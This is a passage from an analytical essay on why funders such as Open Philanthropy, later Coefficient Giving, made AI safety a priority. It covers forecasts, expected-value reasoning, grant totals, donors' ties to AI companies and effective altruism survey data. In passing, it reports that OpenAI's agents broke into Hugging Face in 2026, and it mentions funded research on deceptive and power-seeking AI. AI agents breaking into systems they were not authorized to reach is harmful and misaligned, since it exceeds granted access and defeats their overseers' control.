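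Karnofsky also wrote that if he had forecast a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI would still have been one of the funder's focus areas, but with a lower priority. So by his account, the size of the stakes was enough to make AI a focus area, and the forecast raised its priority.

Karnofsky (2016) based that forecast largely on conversations with friends. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* cited a survey of leading researchers whose median answer gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2024. Karnofsky suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff, and he put more weight on detailed conversations with three young researchers who were close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he warned that they were not a representative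 sample. Effective altruism and forecasts may therefore not be separate explanations for the priority, since both can be traced to these conversations.

### Why job loss ranked lower

Karnofsky sorted the dangers into three groups. Misuse risks come from people, such as dictators or terrorists, who use AI to develop other powerful technologies. Accident risks come from systems that pursue badly specified goals. "Other risks" include the effects of widespread ordinary use, especially unemployment and inequality. He tentatively gave these a lower priority because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and because he thought them less extreme and somewhat less neglected.

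Most moral views, including those that don't add up harms across people, support starting early on a danger that may arrive suddenly and helping where few others are helping. A critic might still doubt that society will use the extra time a gradual change allows to protect displaced workers, but that is a disagreement about politics.

Without aggregation, it is harder to judge whether job loss is "less extreme." Dying is obviously worse than losing a job, but Karnofsky's impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. He therefore had to weigh a small chance of an enormous harm against a presumably larger chance of a milder one. The table compares the two using invented numbers and counts only people alive now.

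| | Mass unemployment | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| People affected | 100 million | 8 billion |
| Loss to each person if it happens | 1 healthy year | 40 healthy years |
| Expected total loss | 50 million years | 320 million years |
| Expected loss to each person at risk | 6 months | about 15 days |

The totals favour work on catastrophe by more than six to one. Someone who compares individual complaints instead of summing them, and discounts each by its probability, would put the workers first, because each worker stands to lose about twelve times as much in expectation as each person a catastrophe would affect. Without the discount, catastrophe comes first again, because each victim would lose 40 years and each worker only one. The funder's criterion of importance counts the people affected, so Karnofsky's ranking followed the totals.

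### A sceptic changes his mind

In 2011 Karnofsky had argued on GiveWell's blog that donors should not take expected-value estimates literally. A donor already has some idea of how much good charities usually do. A rough new estimate should move the donor only part of the way from that starting point, and the rougher it is, the less it should move them. If the starting belief and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, then

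adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m is the value of a typical charity, s is how widely charities vary, x is the new estimate and e is its likely error. Suppose that m is 0, s is 1, and the error is always as large as the estimate. An estimate of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001. Past a certain point, a bigger claim makes the charity less attractive.

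Karnofsky still wanted to do the most expected good, but he thought speculative arguments gave bad estimates of it. He was not objecting to consequentialism or to adding up benefits.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had known supporters of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, since 2007. They showed him Bostrom's calculation about unused starlight. Many of them seemed to argue that the institute was the best charity because its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success was enough. Karnofsky rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone demands your money by promising an unimaginably large reward that you can't quite rule out. The term came from the institute's own circle, and the institute itself opposed such arguments.

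His 2012 critique added the technical objection that future AI might work as a "tool" that offers answers for people to act on, whereas the institute assumed "agents" that act on their own. The lack of impressive endorsements bothered him more. He reasoned that if the danger were real, there would be experts on it, and that their silence probably meant they had good counterarguments.

Between 2012 and 2015, Karnofsky came to believe that there were no such experts. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in machine learning and got the impression that most of their colleagues had never thought about the question. He expected researchers to ignore or dismiss Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it won a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell agreed with part of it, and nobody seemed to be using Karnofsky's tool argument. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that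 the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. Progress in deep learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

These were all changes in what Karnofsky believed about AI and the people who study it. His ethics seem to have changed much less. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (July 2014), written before he made AI a priority, he broadly accepted that most of his impact might come through future generations. Without that view, he wrote, he would probably have favoured helping the poor in developing countries. He gave Bostrom's argument only limited weight because it relied on speculative predictions about a distant future. He also denied that caring about the future meant concentrating on catastrophes, noting that people who built steam engines had done a great deal for later generations without planning to.

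He therefore already cared about future people, and by his own account that concern mattered, but for years it did not lead him to fund AI safety. It is harder to say whether he would have funded it in 2016 without that concern, because by then he also thought the danger might arrive within the lifetimes of people already alive.

Karnofsky's attitude to speculative reasoning also changed, a shift that is hard to classify as either ethics or forecasting. He had believed that good ideas come from trial and error and that abstract argument is unreliable. Reading history softened this view. He was struck by how many of Jeremy Bentham's conclusions, such as those on slavery and women's rights, looked prescient even though Bentham had reached them by simple utilitarian logic that many contemporaries found repugnant. Karnofsky became more willing to take simple arguments with strange conclusions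 seriously, and he gave the case for AI risk as one example.

### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving, the idea that a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. He was willing to back work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

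A donor who gives this way cannot require strong evidence or expert agreement, because ideas that have both usually have funders already. Karnofsky expected outsiders to see his best grants as overconfident, thinly supported by evidence and made within a closed circle of friends. He admitted that they might sometimes be right, and he required staff to disclose personal ties and seek out opposing views. But the approach makes bad grants hard to recognize, since a mistaken idea can look like a brilliant neglected one for years.

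One of Karnofsky's shortcuts also favoured AI. Because probabilities were often unavailable, the funder judged importance largely by how much good a project would do in its best plausible case. Once a scenario counts as plausible, this method ignores how likely it is, so a problem with huge but improbable stakes scores as high as one with huge and probable stakes. But Karnofsky also applied hits-based giving to macroeconomic policy, so that approach alone can't explain why he chose AI.

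### Why one sum did not decide the whole budget

A funder that ranked everything by expected value might have given all its money to campaigns for hens, leaving nothing for AI or malaria. In the original *Worldview Diversification* essay, Karnofsky estimated that campaigns against battery cages improved a year of a hen's life for about one cent, while GiveWell's top charity saved a year of human life for about $100. On these figures, the campaigns do 100 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life counts for a hundredth as much as a human's, and no good if it counts for nothing.

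Open Philanthropy decided to divide its money among worldviews instead, partly because of diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in a field such as AI risk, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. At that rate, if a donor has ten equal sums and the first does 5 units of good under the best worldview, spending all ten there does 10 units. If the first sum spent under each of nine other worldviews does 1 unit, spending one sum on each of the ten does 14 units in total.

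This argument fails if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, and longtermист estimates put the ratio far higher. In Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious set of estimates, AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. Karnofsky agreed that a gap that large would probably outweigh diminishing returns, but he did not believe it existed. He treated the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value, partly because he doubted his whole method of modelling expected value.

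He also made an argument that does not require a common scale. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before learning which of them would be rich, they might decide that whoever ended up with most of it should support everyone's best causes until returns diminish. Under the same guess about returns, the rich person would give up half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain far more by theirs.

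Coefficient Giving now bases its reasoning mainly on the idea that some values can't be measured on a common scale. It lists four worldviews, centred on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. It contrasts an outlook that emphasises reciprocity among people alive today with one that adds up welfare over millions of years, and it sees no neutral way to choose between them.

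### Researching the forecasts

In 2019 Open Philanthropy began building a team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially its beliefs about AI. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* an early summary of the hypotheses the team set out to test: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

"Soon" was about when transformative AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra's report on this question drew on comparisons with biology, and Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. "Fast" was about how quickly AI would improve once it came close to human ability. Tom Davidson addressed "big" by asking whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. "Bad" was about catastrophe and included Carlsmith's work on AI systems that seek power.

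None of the four hypotheses is about ethics. The team wanted the reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the funder's staff could follow it and find the mistakes, as readers could with GiveWell's reports on bednets. But that outsider could agree with every forecast and still think the money should go to malaria. The programme started three years after AI had become a major priority, so it cannot have caused the original decision to prioritize AI, though its results could have reversed that decision.

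The FTX Future Fund was more openly longtermist. It launched in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects. That September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. In its prize questions, the fund took for granted that the long-term future mattered. The fund ended two months later, when FTX collapsed.

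80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, using criteria much like Open Philanthropy's. In March 2025 it decided to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well, and one of its main reasons was that this might happen by 2030. The nearer date increased the share of the organization's effort that went to AI, which it already ranked first.

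EA Funds, which gives smaller grants, made a similar change in 2026, when it closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund. For now, the new fund supports work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. Concern for future generations can't explain that restriction, because an engineered pandemic could also end humanity's future.

### Do funders still argue from future generations?

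When Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to co-CEO in 2021, it divided its leadership between global health and longtermism. It wrote explicitly that it tended to judge longtermist grants by how much they raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future", which is close to Bostrom's maxipok rule.

Around 2023, funders began to drop the word "longtermism". Open Philanthropy replaced it in one team's name with "global catastrophic risks", and *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* listed similar changes at other funds. Barnes thought the new language might bring more money to longtermist causes. In a reply under the heading *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, an organization that recommends giving opportunities said that some donors want to protect future generations, while others think preventing catastrophe is the best way to help people alive today. It wanted a term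 that included both groups but would still recommend projects that made sense only to longtermists, so the change in vocabulary is weak evidence of a change in motive.

The more recent statements about AI leave future generations out. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) gives three reasons for concentrating on the worst AI disasters. Preventing them is a public good that markets neglect, competition encourages companies to spend too little on safety, and governments and civil society have responded slowly. These are reasons for a philanthropist to step in, but they would apply equally to a minor danger. To show that the danger is major, the update relies on the view of many experts that AI could endanger human civilization.

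In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* said the organization was giving more and deciding faster because transformative AI might arrive within a few years and a wave of new donors might soon need organizations capable of using their money. *Project Tailwind*, the funder's call for people to found AI safety organizations, compared AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which all have inspectors or regulators to catch dangerous failures. Someone who cared only about people alive now could agree with all of this.

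However, the older reasoning remains. The funder's general account of its worldviews still includes preventing events that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Berger also told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the original interest in AI came from "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This is expected-value reasoning, which applies whether or not future people are counted.

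### How far to trust a stated reason

Karnofsky's essays are better evidence of Open Philanthropy's reasons than its published explanations of individual grants, because his judgement carried great weight in the choice of causes. In 2016, staff recommended grants in internal papers, and other employees turned those papers into public explanations after decision-makers had approved the basic ideas. Karnofsky wanted this separation so that staff would not avoid good grants that were hard to justify in print. As a result, the public explanations may leave out what persuaded the decision-makers.

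Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health and did not fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind after watching AI progress and trusting the people closest to it, and she says no single argument persuaded her. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger also recalls doubting that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. A few staff made the expected-value case, and the donors left them free to act on it.

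Karnofsky worried that those staff might be in an echo chamber. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was based. He judged that his social circle had been a minor influence on him. Readers cannot check that judgement from his essays, and he may not have been able to check it himself.

His claim that shorter forecasts raise the priority of AI is easier to test, because it implies that funding will grow when forecasts shorten. This happened in 2025 and 2026. But the main donors also wanted to give money away faster in those years, and Coefficient Giving is significantly increasing its 2026 grants for global health and farm animals too, which shorter AI forecasts do not explain.

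## Where the money went

People worked on the dangers of advanced AI for about fifteen years before anyone gave them much money. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, begins its history with the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI that could match people at any cognitive task. The institute turned to safety in 2005, after its staff realized that such a machine might do great harm or even cause extinction. This new belief was enough to reverse the institute's direction, because someone who wants the best possible future for humanity has reason to speed AI up or slow it down depending on whether they think it is harmless.

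The field's first money came from a few private donors. The institute's lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated mission of building human-level AI, and Thiel became its first investor. He was therefore funding both warnings about the technology and attempts to build it.

Larger sums arrived in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, and joined Thiel, Sam Altman and others in promising $1 billion to OpenAI, then also a non-profit. OpenAI received much less than they promised. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands 160M Commitment* (2026) puts a recent $160 million grant at about four times what Musk gave OpenAI at its launch, which implies he gave about $40 million.

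Open Philanthropy became the field's main funder after 2016 and had given it $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff link its rise to a shift of influence from the Singularity Institute to effective altruists who expected AI to improve gradually and thought the technical problems were easier to solve. Both groups feared extinction, so the shift had more to do with different forecasts than different ethics. Money increasingly went to experiments on real systems and to people who worked closely with AI companies.

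Some of that $330 million may not have reduced risk. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and some people in the field think this helped the company succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant, which they can do even if they agree completely about ethics.

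### A billion dollars a year

Spending has since grown very quickly. The table gives the amounts that Coefficient Giving reports committing to two of its programmes.

| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

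Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI programme in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Smith reports that the funder is on track to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, so AI will account for roughly half of that.

Biosecurity funding grew about as fast as AI funding in 2025, the year the AI programme's budget doubled. The AI programme received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. Shorter AI forecasts are the obvious explanation for the AI programme's growth, and they might explain both increases if the funder expects AI to help people make dangerous pathogens. The donors' wish to give faster might also explain both.

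Other funders back some of the same organizations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving among the research group's main supporters. But many organizations depend heavily on a single funder. Resolution, a non-profit that tries to make AI alignment more rigorous, received the $160 million grant within weeks of its launch in June 2026, and Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. The grant equals nearly half the total Open Philanthropy had given the field by 2023.

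Resolution's *Announcing Our USD160M Grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. A $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman took 12 days. It is for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

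### Which dangers the big grants address

Coefficient Giving gives amounts for four large AI grants in its account of 2026.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research | 52 per cent |
| Redwood Research | $70 million or more, over two years | Research on deceptive AI and how to control it | 23 per cent |
| Epoch AI | $68 million, over three years | Public data on AI progress and its economics | 22 per cent |
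| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety | 3 per cent |

About three-quarters of this money pays for research on misalignment, or 78 per cent if Tsimerman's institute is included. None of the four grants is mainly for misuse, policy, present harms or the welfare of AI systems, although policymakers can use Epoch's data. The funder chose to publicize these grants, and they come from a programme defined largely by technical work, so the funder's overall giving is broader than this sample. Its biosecurity budget covers one of the most serious kinds of misuse, and it also has a team for AI policy.

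The emphasis on misalignment appears elsewhere, including in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited technical proposals in 2025. By contrast, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call for work on how AI will affect health and well-being, particularly in poorer countries. The call offers $10 million to $30 million, or 1 to 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to its AI programme this year.

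Grants for training are harder to sort by type of risk, but they may have the longest-lasting influence. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, admits between 4 and 7 per cent of applicants. Coefficient Giving reports that over 80 per cent of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the biggest AI companies and in government institutes. These researchers may bring the funder's priorities to organisations that never applied for its grants.

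### What limits a grant total

A funder's yearly total depends on more than how important it thinks a problem is. As a simplification, the total is the smallest of three amounts:

grants = min(s × B, C, A)

Here B is the funder's total budget, s is the share it would like to spend on AI, C is the most its staff can assess, and A is the most good projects can use. Ethics affects s directly. Suppose a funder has $1 billion and enough staff to assess $150 million of AI grants. If a philosophical argument persuades it to raise s from 20 to 40 per cent, its AI grants stay at $150 million until it hires more people.

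A shortage of grantmakers seems to have limited Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, who made grants in that area, agreed that it had held spending back for a year or two, in reply to a critic who thought the funder gave surprisingly little. His team also looked for good projects it was missing and was surprised by how few were ready to fund. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, says staff time is still its main constraint in 2026, even with a billion dollars going out. Low totals in the early 2020s are therefore poor evidence that the funder cared little about AI, and part of the later rise came from faster decisions and more staff.

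Even if we knew s, we could not infer the ethics behind it. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 per cent of the risk from AI. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent, and that the catastrophe would come soon and take 40 years of life from each of the 8 billion people alive. The spending then saves 32 million expected years of life at about $31 each, which beats Coefficient Giving's usual standard of $50 without counting future people. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, each year costs about $310, and the grants miss that standard unless the donor also counts future generations.

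The money pays researchers' salaries and determines which problems they can work on full-time, whether the donor counts future generations or simply thinks the risk is higher.

### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund, one of the field's two largest funders, collapsed within days in November 2022. It had committed about $160 million by September, some of it to pandemics and other causes besides AI. When the FTX exchange failed, the fund's entire staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new longtermist commitments while it reconsidered how good a project had to be to get funding now that there was less money available.

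These donors and grantmakers made smaller grants as their wealth fell, and nothing suggests that they changed their minds about future generations that month. This is good evidence that the amount of money reaching AI safety depended on how a few people's investments performed, even if ethics had first led those people to AI. Campos and Schiff use the scandal to argue that a movement with a handful of rich donors shares those donors' risks, and that a broader base of supporters would make it more resilient.

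FTX and its sister trading firm had invested $500 million in Anthropic, the AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. This was more than three times what the Future Fund had committed in grants. After FTX went bankrupt, administrators sold the shares to other investors for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic kept the $500 million, while non-profits with unpaid grants had to look for another donor.

AI safety kept its priority with the funders who remained. Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 was more than half of what Open Philanthropy had given the field in all the years to 2023, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of grant. It is unclear whether the ranking depended on FTX's money, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and the public and politicians began to take AI much more seriously. Nobody can tell how well the field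 would have recovered if ChatGPT had not come out then.

### Foundations, governments and companies

Foundations that start from concerns about justice or democracy have organized on a large scale more recently. In October 2025, ten of them announced Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. The members were the MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard, Lumina, Kapor and Doris Duke foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. Their areas include democracy, education, culture and work.

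That is $100 million a year on average, or about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to its AI programme in 2026. The gap would have been much smaller in 2024, when $100 million was about 60 per cent of the programme's figure. The comparison leaves out the ten foundations' separate grants and Coefficient Giving's other work on AI, but it still suggests that philanthropic funding for catastrophic risk has pulled far ahead only recently, well after longtermist philosophers had made their case.

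Funders can share the same ethics and still set different priorities. When Smith suggested to Berger that donors like his were neglecting American democracy, Berger replied that Coefficient Giving funds such work but does not spend more on it because the area is less neglected. A donor who values democracy as much as the MacArthur Foundation does could reason the same way. However, that reply is less convincing for work on how AI affects democracy, because Humanity AI's budget is small compared with the money now going to alignment.

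Governments also fund the field. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the body that became its AI Security Institute, an amount comparable to what the largest philanthropic funder was then granting for AI each year. Berger thinks government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and he wants philanthropy to train experts whom regulators can later hire. If that happens, private donors' priorities will influence public ones even where governments pay the salaries.

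Companies have far more money than either. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised over $80 billion, about 80 times Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments for the year. Companies spend most of their money building and selling products, and their spending on safety research rarely appears in grant records. Counting only grants therefore understates the resources behind misalignment research. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for that research because customers want systems that follow instructions. They have less reason to fund research into whether their products concentrate power or should exist.

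### Anthropic's pledges

The next large sums may come from Anthropic's shares. The company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. In October 2026, a month before its stock market listing, Anthropic's *Investing in the Public Benefit* announced that the company would also commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* values the company at $1.5 trillion, which would make the first 5 per cent worth $75 billion.

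Employees have also made pledges. Olson (2026), in *How AI Giants Will Reshape Global Philanthropy*, reports that roughly half of them take part in a matching scheme in which the company gave $3 for every $1 donated by early staff. Olson also reports that the foundation that controls OpenAI holds 26 per cent of that company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Berger described to Smith one projection in which the two companies' listings add about $40 billion a year to giving, if donors spend a tenth of their new assets annually.

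Nobody yet knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic says its safety research will mostly stay inside the company, and the only problem it names as a possible use for the fund is AI's effect on workers. It has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, more than Coefficient Giving's AI programme committed to all its grantees in 2024. In 2016 Karnofsky tentatively ranked unemployment below accidents and misuse. If the new fund gives AI's effect on workers a high priority, the largest pool of AI money will not be allocated according to that ranking.

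The personal gifts of Anthropic's founders may follow aggregative consequentialism more closely. Several founders have ties to effective altruism, and KQED recounts that Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei became friends as students while discussing which charities could do the most good. In 2010 Amodei wrote on GiveWell's blog that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. He was writing about health charities, but the comparison shows a future donor to many causes putting numbers on how bad different outcomes are.

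Pledges of shares can also lose their value, as people waiting for FTX grants discovered. Stan (2026) objects in *AI Safety's Funding Wave Is Waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, was operating on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If the next such grant comes from AI wealth, a fall in AI stocks could reduce the investigators' budgets just when struggling companies are tempted to spend less on safety.

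### Funders with shares in AI companies

A donor who owns part of an AI company may also hesitate to fund work that would hurt it. Campos and Schiff compare the field's social world to one in which environmental activists and oil executives are close friends. They warn that these ties could discourage the main organizations from funding anything that AI companies would find too hostile.

The most prominent case is Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. On the day of the listing, *The New York Times* reported that he and Tuna had moved their stake, by then worth billions, into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces much of the story. Moskovitz says in the story that the couple invested "to promote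 safety, not racing", and calls on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders cannot check whether it funds work on AI policy.

Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving Commits Future Equity from Its AI and Biosecurity Investments* (2026) says that Coefficient Giving will, as standard practice, give any shares it receives from these investments directly to the foundation, which buys bednets. The aim is to keep the funder's work on AI policy credibly independent. This removes most of the financial interest but perhaps not all of it. Coefficient Giving has supported the foundation for 15 years, so if the shares do well, it can cut its own malaria grants and spend the savings elsewhere.

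Coefficient Giving also bans its staff from trading on inside information and from trading shares in any company on a restricted list, though they may hold index funds. A trading ban cannot remove the attraction of a future job at an AI company. Carlsmith, who led the team that examined the funder's beliefs about AI, left for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. People may have excellent reasons for such a move, but colleagues who hope to follow have some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

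Shares in Anthropic cannot explain why Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, because the company did not exist until 2021. They could have affected which AI risks the funder chose later. Research that makes AI systems obey their developers is good for an AI company's business, whereas a campaign for a moratorium is not. A shareholder and a longtermist could therefore both put most of their money into work on misalignment, and the four large grants of 2026 fit either motive.

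Moskovitz's call to slow down counts against the idea that investing in AI companies has made funders loyal to them, although he had already given up the personal profit that might have kept him quiet. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's Culture Clash*, likewise describes Anthropic as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Refused applications would be a better test than public statements. If funders with ties to AI companies turned down well-run campaigns for strict regulation more often than other funders did, that would support the idea, but lists of successful grants don't include refusals.

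## Surveys of the movement and experiments with the public

Surveys can record both a person's ethical views and the causes they favor, whereas grant records show only what donors chose to fund. The research group Rethink Priorities has done this on a large scale through its Effective Altruism Survey. Since 2015, the group has asked people in the movement to rate causes, and since 2022 it has also asked whether they accept some of the philosophical ideas that might explain their ratings.

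Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports how about 1,850 people rated causes in 2024. Of these respondents, 35 per cent called AI risks a top priority, compared with 30 per cent for global health and poverty. But the average ratings of the two causes were level, and about 70 per cent of respondents placed each of them at or near the top.

The survey also asked people how they would divide the movement's resources. Highly engaged members gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks, while less engaged members gave 29.7 per cent. The gap was wider for causes that help people in the near term, to which highly engaged members gave 29.6 per cent and less engaged members gave 45.8 per cent. Engagement predicted people's priorities far better than age, gender or student status did.

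Members as a whole gave 35 per cent to longtermist causes. Coefficient Giving, the main funder, will spend roughly half of its 2026 money on AI alone. These figures are only loosely comparable because forecasts about AI changed between 2024 and 2026, but they do not suggest that the funder takes its priorities from ordinary members.

### A movement split over longtermism

Four of the survey's statements are close to premises in arguments by Bostrom and by Greaves and MacAskill. The table shows the 2022 answers that Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey*. About 3,000 people took part that year, and answers had changed very little by 2024.

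| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I am roughly risk-neutral, even if that makes it likelier that I achieve nothing | 37% | 41% |
| Most expected value in the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings | 27% | 43% |

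People who accept one of these ideas tend to accept the others, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.47. This means that the answers to one question account for between about 4 and 22 per cent of the variation in the answers to another, so many members accept some of the ideas without the rest. In both years, people who accepted them tended to rate AI higher and global health lower. The survey team describes the links with AI in 2024 as moderate.

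Opinion on longtermism has two peaks, one for and one against, and the average answer in 2024 was neutral, yet AI still ranked highest. If no more than 46 per cent of members agreed with the longtermist statement in 2024, then at least 24 per cent of members placed AI at or near the top without agreeing with it, which is about a third of the 70 per cent who ranked AI that highly. Some of them may still care a great deal about future generations, because the statement makes the strong claim that the far future is the *most* important consideration. But they cannot all have reached their ranking through Greaves and MacAskill's argument.

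A reader of the 2024 results suggested that many members can worry about AI without considering people born a century from now, because they expect dangerous AI within ten years. The survey's researchers replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share to the longtermist category, and less to near-term causes. They added that people who agreed with the longtermist statement also tended to rate AI higher.

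The first half of that reply is weak because the category's label mentioned global catastrophic risks, so someone who feared dying in an AI disaster in 2030 would naturally have put the money there. The second half is better evidence that concern for the far future matters to many people who prioritize AI risk, but a large minority could still have other reasons.

Agreement with the four ideas had little to do with how people rated biosecurity or nuclear security. This pattern is harder to explain, because longtermists also fear engineered pandemics and so should rate biosecurity higher than other members do. Biosecurity may have gained supporters of every outlook after COVID-19. Alternatively, highly engaged members are more likely both to hold the ideas and to favour AI, so perhaps the two are linked partly because people pick up both as they get more involved.

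Support for prioritizing AI risk rose between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, while average agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so a growing belief in longtermism can't explain the rise. A change in what people expected from AI could, since OpenAI released ChatGPT while the 2022 survey was still open. Different people answered the two surveys, though, so some of the change may come from who took part.

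Survey evidence also suggests that the philosophy attracts people before any particular cause does. In a follow-up survey that about 600 people answered in late 2023 and early 2024, most said that the movement's ideas had mattered more than its causes in getting them involved, and 57 per cent thought they would at least probably have joined even if the movement had done little on the causes that interested them most. These answers rely on memory and on guesses about what people would have done, but they are consistent with people first accepting that they should do the most good and later learning from others in the movement that this means working on AI.

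### What members think other members believe

If people learn their priorities from each other, it matters whether they know what others think. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey in which about 250 active effective altruists rated causes and then guessed how the community would rate them. They expected AI and other existential risks to come first, but their own answers put global health, animal welfare and cause prioritization higher. They also predicted that more than 40 per cent of respondents would want longtermist causes to be the movement's main focus, but only about a quarter did.

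AE Studio noticed that the movement's funding matched people's predictions of members' views more closely than it matched members' actual views, and suspected that people were inferring the community's opinion from what large funders did. If so, funders could lead new members to focus on AI whether or not those members accept the ethics behind the funding decisions.

The finding that members are lukewarm about AI is less well supported. AE Studio deliberately excluded people in technical alignment work from this sample, which removed some of AI's keenest supporters. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also cites much larger samples in which AI ranked close behind global health and well ahead of animal welfare, and argues that the movement is divided between highly engaged members who favour longtermist causes and everyone else, rather than lukewarm as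 a whole.

### The moral views of alignment researchers

AE Studio put a similar questionnaire to about 125 alignment researchers. One part scored people on three moral values: tradition, compassion and liberty. The alignment researchers and the effective altruists both cared little about tradition and a lot about compassion. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion, and the alignment researchers scored higher on liberty, which here means freedom from government control.

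None of the three values corresponds to aggregation. A contractualist who refuses to add up harms could score as high on compassion as a utilitarian who adds them up. In the questionnaire, fewer than 15 per cent of either group had a strong taste for taking risks. This seems inconsistent with the idea of a community devoted to long shots, although someone can be cautious in their own life and still be risk-neutral about doing good.

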